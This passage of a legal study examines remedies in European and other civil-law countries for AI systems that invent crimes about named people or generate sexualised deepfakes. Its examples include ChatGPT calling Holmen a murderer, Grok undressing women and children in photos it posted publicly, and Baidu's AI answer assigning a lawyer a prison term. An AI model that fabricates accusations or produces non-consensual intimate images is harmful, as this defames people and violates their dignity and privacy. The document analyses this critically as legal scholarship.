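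His case is harder to correct than Holmen's. The articles that connect his name with child abuse are accurate and he wrote them, so there may be no false document to fix. Removing his articles from the training data would also remove his life's work, and blocking his name would stop the system from telling people about his journalism. He needs the system to stop confusing the author of a report with the person it describes.

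### The Italian fine and the move to Ireland

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 30 March 2023 it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, partly because ChatGPT's answers did not always match the facts. In April it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met several conditions. One was that OpenAI provide a tool to let anyone connecting from Italy, including people who did not use ChatGPT, have inaccurate data about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI introduced an online form for objections and erasure requests, and said it was still researching how to correct inaccurate data.

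The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) then fined OpenAI €15 million for failures involving a data breach, the legal basis for training, information to the public, age checks and an awareness campaign the Garante had ordered. The Garante did not rule on inaccuracy, which it considered a continuing breach, and sent that part of the file to Ireland. Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, initially lists inaccuracy among the breaches but later explains the referral.

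The reason is the GDPR's one-stop-shop mechanism, under which the authority in the country of a company's main or only European establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary was recognised as such an establishment on 15 February 2024. In Holmen's case, noyb objected that the subsidiary was a small, sales-oriented office and that decisions about the model were made in the United States. It accused OpenAI of seeking "protection by inaction" from the Irish authority, but the case did not stay in Norway.

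On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole fine. The judge relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body in which the national authorities cooperate. Under that opinion, a pending case passes to the new lead authority if the company establishes itself in the EU before a final decision. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before February 2024, but the judge found no legal basis for that distinction. She did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds, so the judgment does not clear the company of the breaches. No appeal by the Garante appears to have been reported.

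*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, argues that the ruling may leave nobody able to punish OpenAI for what it did in 2022 and 2023, because the company had no connection with Ireland then. The objection is strong for violations that have ended, such as the failure to report the data breach. It matters less for someone whom a chatbot still describes falsely, because the Irish authority clearly has power over a continuing violation.

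But individuals can hardly rely on these authorities to act quickly. As of March 2026, no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The same article reports that regulatory pressure still had practical effects, including the privacy notice and opt-out that OpenAI introduced within weeks of the Italian ban.

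### Whether a model contains personal data

If the GDPR applies only to a chatbot's answers, OpenAI could satisfy Holmen by making sure that the murder story never appears again. If it also applies to the model, he could demand that OpenAI change the model itself.

Hamburg's data protection authority took the narrower view in a July 2024 discussion paper. It argued that a language model stores fragments of words and numerical relationships between them, not sentences such as "Mia Müller has lied", and that the stored data no longer refers to particular people. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, so the rights to correction and erasure apply to what users enter and what the system answers, but not to the model itself.

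Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, and Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, reject most of this in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024). They point out that models often treat a whole surname as one unit, and that the numbers representing a name depend on the words around it. For example, "Müller" in a sentence about football has a different representation if the preceding sentence mentions Thomas or Gerd. They add that converting information into numbers does not make it anonymous, because encrypted text is still personal data for anyone who has the key. They also cite experiments in which researchers located particular facts inside a model and edited them.

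They concede that Hamburg may be right about people with no online presence. Even if no Mia Müller appears in the training data, a model may complete her name with "has lied" because other people called Mia or Müller appear near such words. They doubt that such a sentence is personal data. This doubt goes too far if the user is asking about a real Mia Müller, since a reader will take the answer to be about her.

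In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board adopted Opinion 28/2024 at the Irish authority's request. The Board said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract data about the people in the training material, or obtain it through ordinary questions, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must assess this model by model, considering all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. The Board also noted that if a developer trained a model unlawfully, authorities can order measures up to the model's deletion.

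The opinion carries more weight than the Hamburg paper because it represents the authorities jointly, but it does not bind courts. It also makes more technical sense, because a model that reliably answers questions about a politician's career plainly contains information about the politician in some form. The Munich court's 2025 finding that a model's weights contained song lyrics supports this view.

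Invented statements fit less easily into this debate. No document described Holmen as a murderer, so the model probably contained no such statement. It may have learned his home town and something about his family, though it could also have guessed them correctly from his Norwegian name. The false part arose when ChatGPT generated the answer. So even on the broader view, the model may contain nothing false to delete, and erasing the true details might not prevent another invention.

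The choice between correcting outputs and changing the model depends only partly on the disputed question of whether the model's weights contain personal data. Even if they don't, a company must take reasonable steps to keep its answers accurate. If it blocks a sentence and the accusation comes back in other words, a reasonable step may be to retrain or edit the model. The dispute matters most when the output has stopped but the person still wants their data removed from the model, and when strangers have downloaded the model, because the developer's filters don't apply to their copies. If the weights contain personal data, whoever runs a copy may also be a controller of that data.

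The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would change the GDPR in ways that favour correcting outputs. It would confirm that companies can rely on their legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to safeguards and a right to object. It would also allow limited processing of sensitive data, such as data about health or sex life, that remains in a training set or model despite precautions. A company that finds such data would have to remove it or, if that required disproportionate effort, prevent the system from using it in its answers. Another change would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that cannot identify the person.

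The proposal leaves the accuracy principle and the right to correction in place. It would do little to weaken a claim like Holmen's, since his name appeared in the answer and a murder conviction is not in the sensitive categories. But it would make it harder to demand that a model be retrained once it no longer repeats someone's medical history. Parliament and the member states' governments can change the text before it becomes law.

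### The Russmedia judgment and its reach

The Court of Justice considered a falsehood posted on a platform in *Russmedia* (C-492/23), decided on 2 December 2025. In 2018 an unknown person placed an advertisement on a Romanian classifieds site. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

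The Court held that the operator and the advertiser were joint controllers. The operator published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, though it had not written this one. Its terms let it use, distribute and change advertisements, and it allowed people to post anonymously. The claim about the woman's sex life counted as sensitive data even though it was false.

An operator in this position must therefore identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and check whether the advertiser is the person shown. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse publication unless the person shown has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying. The Court held that the operator could not avoid these duties by relying on the hosting exemption in the EU's older E-Commerce Directive.

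A claimant does not need this ruling to hold an AI company responsible for its own chatbot, because a company is more clearly a controller for a sentence its system composes than an operator is for a stranger's advertisement. The ruling is still useful because it removes two possible defences. A company cannot argue that invented information is not personal data, and it probably cannot avoid its data protection duties by using the hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act. That Act replaced the older rules without changing the GDPR.

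It is less certain whether an AI company must check sensitive statements before displaying them. The duty would make some sense for Google's AI Overviews or Grok's public posts, because many people can see and copy them, as they could the advertisement. It fits private chats less well, because they expose the victim much less and the Court relied heavily on the loss of control that follows publication on the open internet. If the duty applied strictly, the company would have to block text about a named person's sex life or health unless an exception applied, for example because the person had plainly made the information public.

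What the falsehood is about also matters. An invented affair or illness is sensitive data under Article 9. Criminal convictions come under Article 10, which the Court was not applying when it set out the duty to check in advance in *Russmedia*. *Russmedia* would therefore help Holmen or Bernklau less directly than someone an AI falsely describes as having HIV. A court could extend the ruling's reasoning to invented crimes, since the harm is at least as great.

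Social networks resemble the classifieds site more closely than chatbots do. A network that stores a user's post repeating an AI falsehood may also have terms that let it exploit the post commercially. But it handles far more posts, on every subject, and the Court said the duties depend on what is appropriate to the risks of the particular service. If courts apply the ruling to networks, the hosting exemption will protect them much less against claims by individuals than against claims by companies, which have no GDPR rights.

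### Data rights compared with libel and personality claims

Binns and Edwards argue that data rights may protect people better than libel law. A website attributed to Binns an invented quotation about robots and emotions, which they assume a language model wrote, and placed him at Cambridge instead of Oxford. He could have sued, but the website's owners were hard to identify and probably had little money. Libel law also differs greatly between countries and focuses on compensation, whereas someone like Binns mainly wants the falsehood not to reappear when strangers ask about him. Data protection law gives him a right to correction and an independent regulator to enforce it at no cost to him.

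The argument for using data protection law is convincing when the alternative is English libel law, which requires serious harm to reputation. A harmless invented quotation or the wrong university would hardly meet that test, but both are inaccurate data. The argument is also convincing for people who cannot afford a lawyer.

It is less convincing against the German personality right, which Binns and Edwards do not examine beyond the autocomplete cases. German claimants can obtain an order to stop without proving fault or damage. The doctor in Aachen got his order 27 days after he discovered the falsehood, while Holmen was still waiting after twenty months. A person can sue under the GDPR without waiting for an authority to act, but the Court of Justice decided in September 2025 (C-655/23) that the GDPR gives no right to a preventive order against future unlawful processing. It left member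 states free to provide one, so a German claimant who wants to prevent a falsehood from recurring still depends on national law.

A victim can pursue both routes, using the same letter to demand correction under the GDPR and to give the notice that makes a personality claim safer. A complaint to the data protection authority is most useful where a court is least likely to help, such as for a wrong birth date, an accusation only the victim has seen, or a falsehood that no longer appears but may have left traces in the model. A GDPR claim can also lead to compensation, though a court will want proof of actual damage.

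Binns and Edwards see any remedy that depends on individuals as limited, because most people never learn what a chatbot writes about them, and changing a model for every request could be expensive and reduce its quality. They suggest weighing the seriousness of each error against the cost of correcting it, and propose a public duty to take reasonable care not to spread invented information. Under such a duty, a regulator could act against a system that often invents crimes, without waiting for a victim to find one.

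## Fabricated images, voices and videos of real people

A judge can check a false sentence about a man's conviction against court records, but someone who posts a fabricated photograph of his arrest can argue that they never claimed anything. German constitutional law has had an answer to this defence since 2005, when it arose in a dispute over a magazine's photomontage.

### The executive on the crumbling T

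In 2000 a magazine illustrated an article on Deutsche Telekom's finances with a man in a business suit, sitting unconcerned on a huge, crumbling magenta "T". The head came from a photograph of Telekom's chairman and the body from someone else. The chairman complained that the magazine had made his cheeks fleshier, his neck thicker and his skin paler, and that readers could not tell that his face had been altered. The publisher admitted only to stretching the head by 5% for technical reasons.

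Two lower courts prohibited the picture. The BGH allowed it because any reader could see that the whole image was a montage and would not expect realism. On 14 February 2005 the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG, 2005) overturned the BGH's judgment (1 BvR 240/04). It reasoned that photographs suggest authenticity, so viewers assume that the person really looks as shown. An altered photograph that appears genuine is therefore a false factual assertion, which freedom of opinion does not protect. Readers knew that nobody had sat on a giant letter, but they could not tell that the chairman's face had been altered.

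The Court considered it irrelevant whether the editor meant harm or whether the change was flattering. It exempted only changes that come from the reproduction process and do not affect the picture's message, and suggested that alterations too slight for an ordinary reader to notice might do no real harm. It sent the case back to the BGH because the lower courts had not settled how much the magazine had altered the face.

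The 2005 decision applies well to image models. People who see a synthetic photograph of a man's arrest conclude both that he looks like this and that police arrested him. The case concerned only appearance, but viewers reach the conclusion about the event in the same way. A claimant does not need to find an original photograph, because the comparison is with what the person looks like and what happened.

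This reasoning is weakest in assuming that viewers trust photographs, which was a safer assumption in 2005 than it is now. A defendant could argue, as Google did about AI Overviews, that everyone knows AI-generated material may be unreliable, but the objection to general warnings about AI text applies here too. The argument is stronger for an account that posts only AI pictures and makes that clear.

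### When viewers can see that it is fake

Satire can remove the factual claim, but only as far as viewers recognise the distortion. Under the 2005 decision, a court first identifies the core message. In the Telekom picture, this was that the chairman sat unconcerned on the company's problems, an opinion the magazine could publish. The court then examines the form separately and more leniently, since satire works by exaggeration. If an AI video shows a visibly drunk finance minister riding a dragon over the treasury, viewers will recognise the dragon as invented, but some may believe that the minister drinks, and the absurd setting does not excuse that suggestion.

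A clear label on the picture normally has the same effect as obvious artifice. A label in the caption is less reliable because it disappears when someone saves the image and reposts it. The person who reposts it without the label is then making the factual claim, even if the original author did not. Invisible digital marks do not inform viewers unless a platform reads and displays them. In its guidelines on the EU AI Act's transparency rules, the European Commission (2026) only encourages platforms to preserve such marks.

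The same guidelines state that a label should not influence the assessment of whether content is illegal. Complying with a labelling duty does not make a picture lawful, but a label is still relevant evidence under German personality rights law, where part of the test is whether viewers were deceived.

Labelling a picture as AI-generated does not help when the picture violates human dignity. In 1987 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on cartoons that showed the Bavarian premier Franz Josef Strauß as a copulating pig. Nobody could have taken them for fact, but the Court held that they attacked his human dignity and that artistic freedom did not protect them. A realistic nude picture of a colleague with "AI-generated" across the bottom is a stronger case. Viewers know that the picture is fake, but everyone she works with can still see a stranger's imagined version of her naked body.

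### Gaps in the image right

Section 22 of the Art Copyright Act (KUG) of 1907 also prohibits distributing or publicly displaying a person's likeness without their consent. Section 23 makes exceptions, for instance for pictures from contemporary history and pictures that serve a higher interest of art, unless publication would violate a legitimate interest of the person shown. The claimant does not have to prove that the picture is false, so the statute is often a simpler basis for a claim than the general personality right.

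Under German law, a picture can be a person's likeness even if that person was never photographed for it. In 2022 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) treated a poster for a Tina Turner tribute show as Turner's likeness because the singer on it looked deceptively like her. By the same reasoning, an AI portrait that people take for a real person should count as that person's likeness. Turner still lost, because the poster advertised a work of art and did not suggest that she took part in the show or endorsed it.

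Section 22 covers only distribution and display, so a man who generates a nude picture of his neighbour and keeps it on his computer does not breach it. She would have to rely on the general personality right, which German courts have also applied to the mere taking of a photograph. Section 23 fits badly too, because a fabricated picture of a real summit does not document contemporary history, however newsworthy the summit. An image model may also happen to produce a face that strongly resembles someone the user has never heard of. Because the statute depends on recognition, not intention, that person could have a claim against whoever publishes the picture, though a court would probably want evidence that people had recognised them.

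### The right to one's voice

The Art Copyright Act does not mention voices. LG Berlin II (2025) had to fill that gap on 20 August 2025 (2 O 202/24), in a case that heise's *Personal rights* says was about the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis. The defendant ran a video channel with 190,000 subscribers and an online shop that sold "woke zero" T-shirts. He used an AI voice in two videos that mocked the government of the time and ended with a reference to the shop. Some commenters named the dubbing actor.

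The defendant argued that his software had suggested a voice with a heroic sound, that he had paid for it, and that listeners would think of the film star and not the dubbing actor. The court replied that everyone knows the star is not German and that his films are dubbed. It treated the clone like an imitation by a human impersonator. In 1989, a Hamburg court had stopped an impersonator from imitating a dead comedian. The Court found that a considerable part of the audience would assume that the dubbing actor had spoken the commentary or agreed to it. It considered the defendant's payment to the software company irrelevant, because nothing showed that the actor had consented to the clone.

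The court left open whether the protection comes from sections 22 and 23 by analogy or directly from the general personality right, since the actor won under both. Satire did not help the defendant, because he was mocking the government, not the actor, and used the famous voice to attract clicks and customers. The court awarded the actor a notional licence fee and counted the missing AI label against the defendant.

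A label would have weakened the actor's case but might not have defeated it. The court called the confusion about who was speaking decisive, and a clear announcement at the start of each video would have reduced that confusion. But the court also held that only the owner of a voice may exploit its economic value, and using a labelled clone still exploits it. The ruling does not decide whether a work of art may use a cloned voice if listeners will think that the person really said the words.

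The Beijing Internet Court reached a similar result on 23 April 2024 on a firmer statutory basis, since Article 1023 of the Chinese Civil Code applies the rules on a person's image to their voice. A voice actor surnamed Yin had made recordings for a media company, which passed them to a software firm. The firm turned them into a text-to-speech product, which others resold. The court held that Yin's right extended to an AI voice that listeners could recognise as hers, and that owning the recordings did not entitle the media company to license her voice for AI. Both companies had to pay damages, but businesses further down the chain did not, because they were not at fault. The Berlin defendant had also bought the voice from a supplier, but he had to pay because the claim against him, for the value of what he had used, does not depend on fault.

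### What Grok generated

Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of X could have Grok edit pictures posted on the platform. People asked it to undress women and children in ordinary photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Around 9 January 2026, xAI restricted image generation to paying users, and on 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer put real people into revealing clothing. Two days later, journalists at The Guardian could still make and post such videos.

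The best-known figures come from the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning organisation, which estimated from a sample that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in the first 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. An estimated 23,338 of them appeared to depict children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes these as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That goes further than the estimate, because not all sexualised images of people who look like children will meet a legal definition of abuse material. These numbers would still be alarming if the estimate were several times too high.

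### The Amsterdam injunction

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, went to court because regulators were acting too slowly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*. Dutch law lets a suitable foundation sue in the public interest, so no victim had to come forward. The Amsterdam District Court (2026) granted Offlimits' claims in preliminary proceedings on 26 March 2026.

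The judge based the order on the GDPR for pictures of real people, because Grok processed their personal data without checking whether they had consented. Pictures of invented children contain no one's personal data, so for those the judge relied on the Dutch Civil Code's general rule on unlawful acts. Neither basis required a finding that viewers believed the pictures were real.

The companies' lawyers wrote on 6 March that they "categorically reject" any suggestion that Grok could still produce such material. On 9 March Offlimits uploaded a photograph of a man and got a video of him undressing. In court the companies argued that nobody could guarantee complete compliance, which the judge found hard to reconcile with the letter. The companies had not tested prompts that mentioned children's ages, because the law forbids generating such material.

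xAI's main defence was that the user makes the picture and Grok is only a tool. It is a better argument here than it was for song lyrics or invented convictions, since someone who types "undress her" has dictated the result. The judge held that it did not prevent an order. xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful pictures, whether or not it is liable for them alongside the user. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) summarises the ruling as requiring both companies to prevent unlawful output although third parties write the prompts.

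The judgment is a narrower precedent on deployer liability than its reception suggests. The judge found it plausible that the companies were contributing unlawfully to a climate of online abuse, but expressly did not decide whether they are liable for individual pictures. A victim who wants compensation for one picture would still have to argue that the companies are liable for it. The judge also called xAI an "internet intermediary", a label that normally fits companies carrying other people's content, whereas the Hamburg court had treated Grok's posts about Campact as xAI's own.

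The order bars xAI from generating or distributing pictures that undress people living in the Netherlands without their express consent. It also bars xAI from generating or distributing, in the Netherlands, material that counts as child pornography under Dutch law. X's American and Irish companies may not offer Grok on X while it breaches the order, though the American company's ban covers only pictures of real people. Each of the three companies faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Because a photograph doesn't show where somebody lives, the only safe way to comply is to stop Grok from undressing anyone, or to verify consent.

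### Regulators and prosecutors

The Commission opened an investigation of X on 26 January 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok was either part of X or a related system, so the reports should have covered it. The Commission had not reached a decision when she wrote on 3 December 2026.

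Britain's Ofcom opened a case in January under the Online Safety Act, and the Irish Data Protection Commission opened one in February under the GDPR. Paris prosecutors expanded an existing criminal investigation of X to include the images, and Le Monde reported in March that the prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise the company's value.

In the United States, xAI has extended the tool argument by suing a user, a South Carolina man who allegedly used Grok to generate child abuse material (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). Two state attorneys general are suing several of Musk's companies over Grok's sexualised images, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026).

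### The EU's new ban

The affair also changed the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added a ban on AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and on systems that generate child abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system and markets it under its own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system other than for personal, non-professional purposes, such as an advertising agency that prompts an image model. Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a provider breaks the rule if the system's purpose is to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a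 system to make such material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

This standard is less strict than the Amsterdam order. A provider with adequate, up-to-date safeguards does not break the ban when a determined user gets around them, whereas xAI owes the Dutch penalty for any breach of the order. The regulation also lets companies test their systems for child abuse material where national law permits it, which addresses one of the difficulties xAI raised.

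The ban would also have missed many of the pictures that caused the outcry. It covers exposed intimate parts and explicit sexual activity but not realistic partial nudity, so it does not cover a fabricated image of a woman in a bikini, even if she did not consent. She can still use the image right or the GDPR, since the ban leaves national remedies intact. A label on the picture does not affect whether the ban applies, because the test is whether the body, face or voice appears realistic, not whether anyone is deceived.

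On 3 December, a day after the EU's ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still accessible there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, but it may prove difficult because many of these sites are small and operate from outside Europe. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) share this concern in *Targeted and Ignored*. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, including 46 women, to deepfake pornography. The headline figure of one in six women members should be read with care, because only eight had manipulated pictures online at the time. The other results included pages that placed a member's portrait beside a link to an undressing tool, and search entries for content that was gone or may never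 have existed.

EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, accepts in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harm is real but objects that legislators rushed the bans through the wrong procedure. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best answer while authorities hardly enforce the existing ones. This doubt is fair for X, which the Digital Services Act already covered, but less so for small undressing sites, because the Act's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms.

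### Labelling duties and national offences

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required deployers to disclose that an image, recording or video is a deep fake, meaning that it resembles a real person, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. Whether the deployer meant to deceive is irrelevant, as it was to the Constitutional Court in 2005. Evidently satirical or artistic works still need a disclosure, but it can be made in a way that does not spoil them. Private use is exempt, but under a draft of the Commission's guidelines, the exemption would not cover someone who publicly posts a deep fake of a mayor.

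Providers must also build machine-readable marks into their systems' output. The Omnibus postponed this duty to 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before August. The Commission's examples resemble the Telekom case. Replacing a face or changing a body's shape requires a mark, but minor colour correction does not.

None of these rules gives the person shown a claim against the publisher. National statutes approach the problem differently.

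| Law | What it prohibits | Effect of a clear label | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Penal Code, Article 226-8 | Sharing a montage or AI-generated image or speech of a person without consent | No offence under this article | In force, with the AI wording since May 2024; up to two years in prison if online |
| France, Penal Code, Article 226-8-1 | Sharing sexual montages or AI-generated sexual content without consent | None | In force since May 2024; up to three years in prison if online |
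| Italy, Criminal Code, Article 612-quater | Harming a person by sharing deceptive AI-made images, videos or voices without consent | Normally removes the deception | In force since 10 October 2025; one to five years in prison |
| Denmark, draft amendment to the Copyright Act | Publishing realistic digital imitations of a person without consent | No general exemption | Planned start was 31 March 2026, subject to parliament |
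| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional use of deep fakes without disclosure | Fulfils the duty | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Systems for non-consensual intimate material | None | Applies since 2 December 2026 |

French law treats ordinary fakes as wrong because they deceive, and sexual fakes as wrong in themselves. This matches the distinction German courts draw between false assertions and violations of dignity. Italian law also requires unjust harm, so a harmless but convincing fake may not be a crime in Italy.

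The Danish draft comes closest to a personality right, although it would be part of the Copyright Act. It would protect everyone, not only performers, until 50 years after their death, with exceptions for satire, parody and social criticism. Because the wrong is imitating someone without consent, whether an exception applies would matter more than whether the imitation is labelled as AI-generated. Anyone relying on the draft would first need to check whether the Danish parliament adopted it, and in what form.

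The French and Italian offences target whoever shares the fake. They apply to the company behind an image model only if it publishes the result itself, as Grok's account on X did, and a prosecutor would still have to prove criminal intent. Martin Bernklau's complaint about Copilot failed because no human had written the text. Someone has usually asked for a fabricated picture, so a criminal complaint about one has a better chance if the police can identify that person.

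## How the answer changes in other civil-law countries

Suppose a search engine's AI answer says a doctor has a criminal conviction that in fact belongs to someone else with the same name. She writes to the company to explain the mistake, but the text stays up. In Germany she could hope to get a court order within weeks, as the doctor in Aachen did, without showing that the company was careless. France, Switzerland and China also protect her name in private law, but they differ on which statute covers an accusation of crime and on how much the company's state of mind matters. Of the three, only China appears to have a judgment on nearly the same facts.

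### France

French law treats a false accusation of crime as an attack on honour, so the doctor's claim would come under the press law of 29 July 1881, which also applies to online text. Article 29 of that law defines defamation as alleging a fact that harms a person's honour or standing. Article 9 of the Civil Code covers a different interest, giving everyone a right to respect for their private life and allowing judges to order urgent measures to protect it.

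The doctor cannot choose whichever statute suits her better. In a plenary ruling of 12 July 2000, the Cour de cassation (2000), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, held that nobody can use the Civil Code's general rule on fault (then Article 1382, now Article 1240) to obtain compensation for an abuse of free expression that the press law covers. University of Texas' *Case Consorts X v. Société Y*, an English translation, shows how this can defeat a claim. A newspaper article had accused a dead man of using torture, and his widow and children sued. The press law protects the memory of the dead only if the author meant to harm the honour of the living heirs, and the article revealed no such intention. The Court rejected the family's argument that the general rule should fill the gap.

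Later decisions extended this exclusion to claims under Articles 9 and 9-1 of the Civil Code (Dupeux and Massis, 2007, *Droit de la presse*). An invented illness or love affair would probably still fall under Article 9, because it concerns private life. Article 9-1, which protects the presumption of innocence, would help a man under investigation whom an AI summary describes as convicted, but not the doctor, who was never investigated.

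The press law gives a claimant only three months from publication to sue, regardless of when she learns of the falsehood. The Cour de cassation (2006) applied an equally strict rule to claims about the presumption of innocence, holding that the claimant must sue within three months and then take a procedural step every three months to show she is still pursuing the case.

For an ordinary web page, the limitation period runs from the day it first went online. An AI answer may have no such day if the system writes its text anew for every search, as the Berlin court found in the perfume case. The doctor could argue that each display is a new publication, which would restart the period. That argument seems sound because the words do change. But under Article 53 of the press law, a summons is void unless it sets out the exact words complained of and the provision they breach, so a summons that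 quotes Monday's version may not cover Tuesday's.

The press law also assumes there is a publisher. Liability follows a set order that starts with the publication director. For online services, a 1982 statute makes the director liable only if someone fixed the message before its release. Otherwise the author is liable, or the producer of the service if there is no author. Nobody at the company fixed or wrote the sentence about the doctor, so "producer" is probably the best fit, but no French court appears to have classified an AI company this way.

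The closest French ruling is about Google's search suggestions. The company Lyonnaise de garantie sued because Google suggested the word "escroc" (crook) next to its name. According to an earlier judgment in the dispute, published by the law firm Lexing, Google argued that only a natural person can commit a press offence, that publishing is an intellectual act, that its suggestions expressed "no conscious thought", and that everyone knew the process was automatic.

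The Paris Court of Appeal ruled against Google, but on 19 June 2013 the Cour de cassation (2013) quashed the decision and sent the case to the appeal court in Versailles. It reasoned that the search suggestions came from a purely automatic process with random results, so Google had not intended to make the remark or to give the words any meaning beyond their juxtaposition and their use as a search aid. Five weeks earlier, Germany's BGH had treated Google's suggestions as Google's own content. Both cases concerned the same feature, but the German claim did not depend on anybody's intention.

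The 2013 reasoning applies only partly to AI answers. An answer is at least as automatic and random as a suggestion, but a sentence stating that a doctor received a prison term has a meaning of its own and does not help the user type a query. A French judge could therefore distinguish the ruling without contradicting it, much as the Munich judges distinguished the German autocomplete case.

The finding on intention would be harder to get around, because nobody at the company wished to say anything about the doctor. French courts normally presume an intention to defame from the words themselves and leave the speaker to show good faith. The 2013 ruling in effect removed that presumption for words that no person had chosen. Her complaint should make a difference, because leaving a specific falsehood online after learning of it is a human decision. The Court relied on how the words came about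 and did not discuss operators that do this.

A company that wins on the point about intention may expose itself to another claim. The 2000 ruling bars ordinary fault claims only for abuses of free expression that the press law covers. If nobody expresses anything through an AI answer, it seems nobody is abusing free expression. The doctor could then argue under Article 1240 that the company was careless in ignoring her complaint, and she would have five years to sue. French courts might reject this, since in 2000 the Court was willing to leave a family with no remedy. But that case concerned an article written by a journalist, which the press law plainly covered.

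If she mainly wants the text removed, her best route is probably a 2004 statute on the digital economy. It lets the president of the civil court use an accelerated procedure to order anyone who can help prevent or stop harm caused by online content to do so. The judge does not have to decide whose words the text contains. She would still be wise to draft the summons to press-law standards, in case the judge treats the claim as one for defamation. A right of reply is less useful because of its procedural requirements. A Paris order of July 2014, included in a case collection by AFJE (2015), the association of French company lawyers, required a prior request to the publisher and strict formalities in court.

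### Switzerland

Under Article 28 of the Swiss Civil Code, a person whose personality rights are unlawfully infringed can sue everyone who takes part in the infringement. An infringement is unlawful unless consent, a statute, or an overriding private or public interest justifies it. Under Article 28a, a court can forbid a threatened infringement, end an existing one, or declare a past one unlawful if its effects continue. These claims do not require fault, but a claim for damages does.

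The Federal Supreme Court ruled on the scope of "takes part" in judgment 5A_792/2011 of 14 January 2013. A politician had attacked someone on a blog hosted on the website of the newspaper *Tribune de Genève*. The newspaper argued that it had merely supplied the space. The Court held that this was enough to count as taking part. Swiss law contained no exemption for hosts, and the judges left it to parliament to create one.

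On this reasoning, it hardly matters for an order to stop whether an AI answer is Google's own statement or a digest of other people's pages, the question that takes up most of the German judgments. Google has taken part in displaying the answer either way. The doctor also doesn't have to complain first, and she can sue even if the answer accurately repeats a false accusation from a web page, which is where the Munich court's reasoning is weakest.

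The company would have to justify the text, for instance by the public's interest in a convenient search tool. Swiss courts regard spreading false statements of fact as unlawful in itself and rarely allow exceptions. They are unlikely to allow one for text that attributes someone else's conviction to a person.

This rule needs limits because, read literally, it covers the laboratory whose model runs inside a clinic's chatbot, and perhaps the firm that rents out the servers. A court can exclude contributions that are too remote. An order also makes sense only against someone able to carry it out, and the developer of a downloaded model cannot. Article 28 helps most where several companies run a service together and each blames the others.

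Articles 28g to 28l add a right of reply to factual statements in periodical media such as newspapers and broadcasters. This right fits AI answers poorly because the answers appear on request and in varying words, and people who read the false version may never see the reply. Swiss procedure also sets stricter conditions for interim orders against periodical media, but an AI service would have difficulty claiming that protection, which could help the doctor.

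No Swiss court appears to have applied Article 28 to an AI answer. The statute's wording leaves less room for doubt than French or German law. But the 2013 case was about a human blogger's text, and a company could still argue that an error shown to one user at a time differs from a public blog.

### The Nanjing lawyer and Baidu

The Chinese Civil Code, in force since 2021, has a whole book on personality rights. Article 1024 protects reputation, meaning how society rates a person's character, standing, talent and credit. Under Article 995, victims can demand an end to the infringement, the restoration of their reputation and an apology. These claims have no time limit, so the French doctor's problem with the three-month limit would not arise.

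Li Xiaoliang, a lawyer in Nanjing, often searched for his own name. NetEase's *“AI智能回答”误称律师“获刑三年”被认定侵权* (2026), a news report that draws on the judgment, describes what he found on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, in September 2024. Baidu suggested searches asking how many years he had been sentenced to and when he had left prison. On 30 September, a search for the length of his sentence produced an "AI smart answer" stating that he had received three years for causing an explosion, beside a photograph of him in his lawyer's robe. Yet when he searched for how long he had been out of prison, the AI answer correctly said that he was a practising lawyer and that nothing showed he had ever been in prison.

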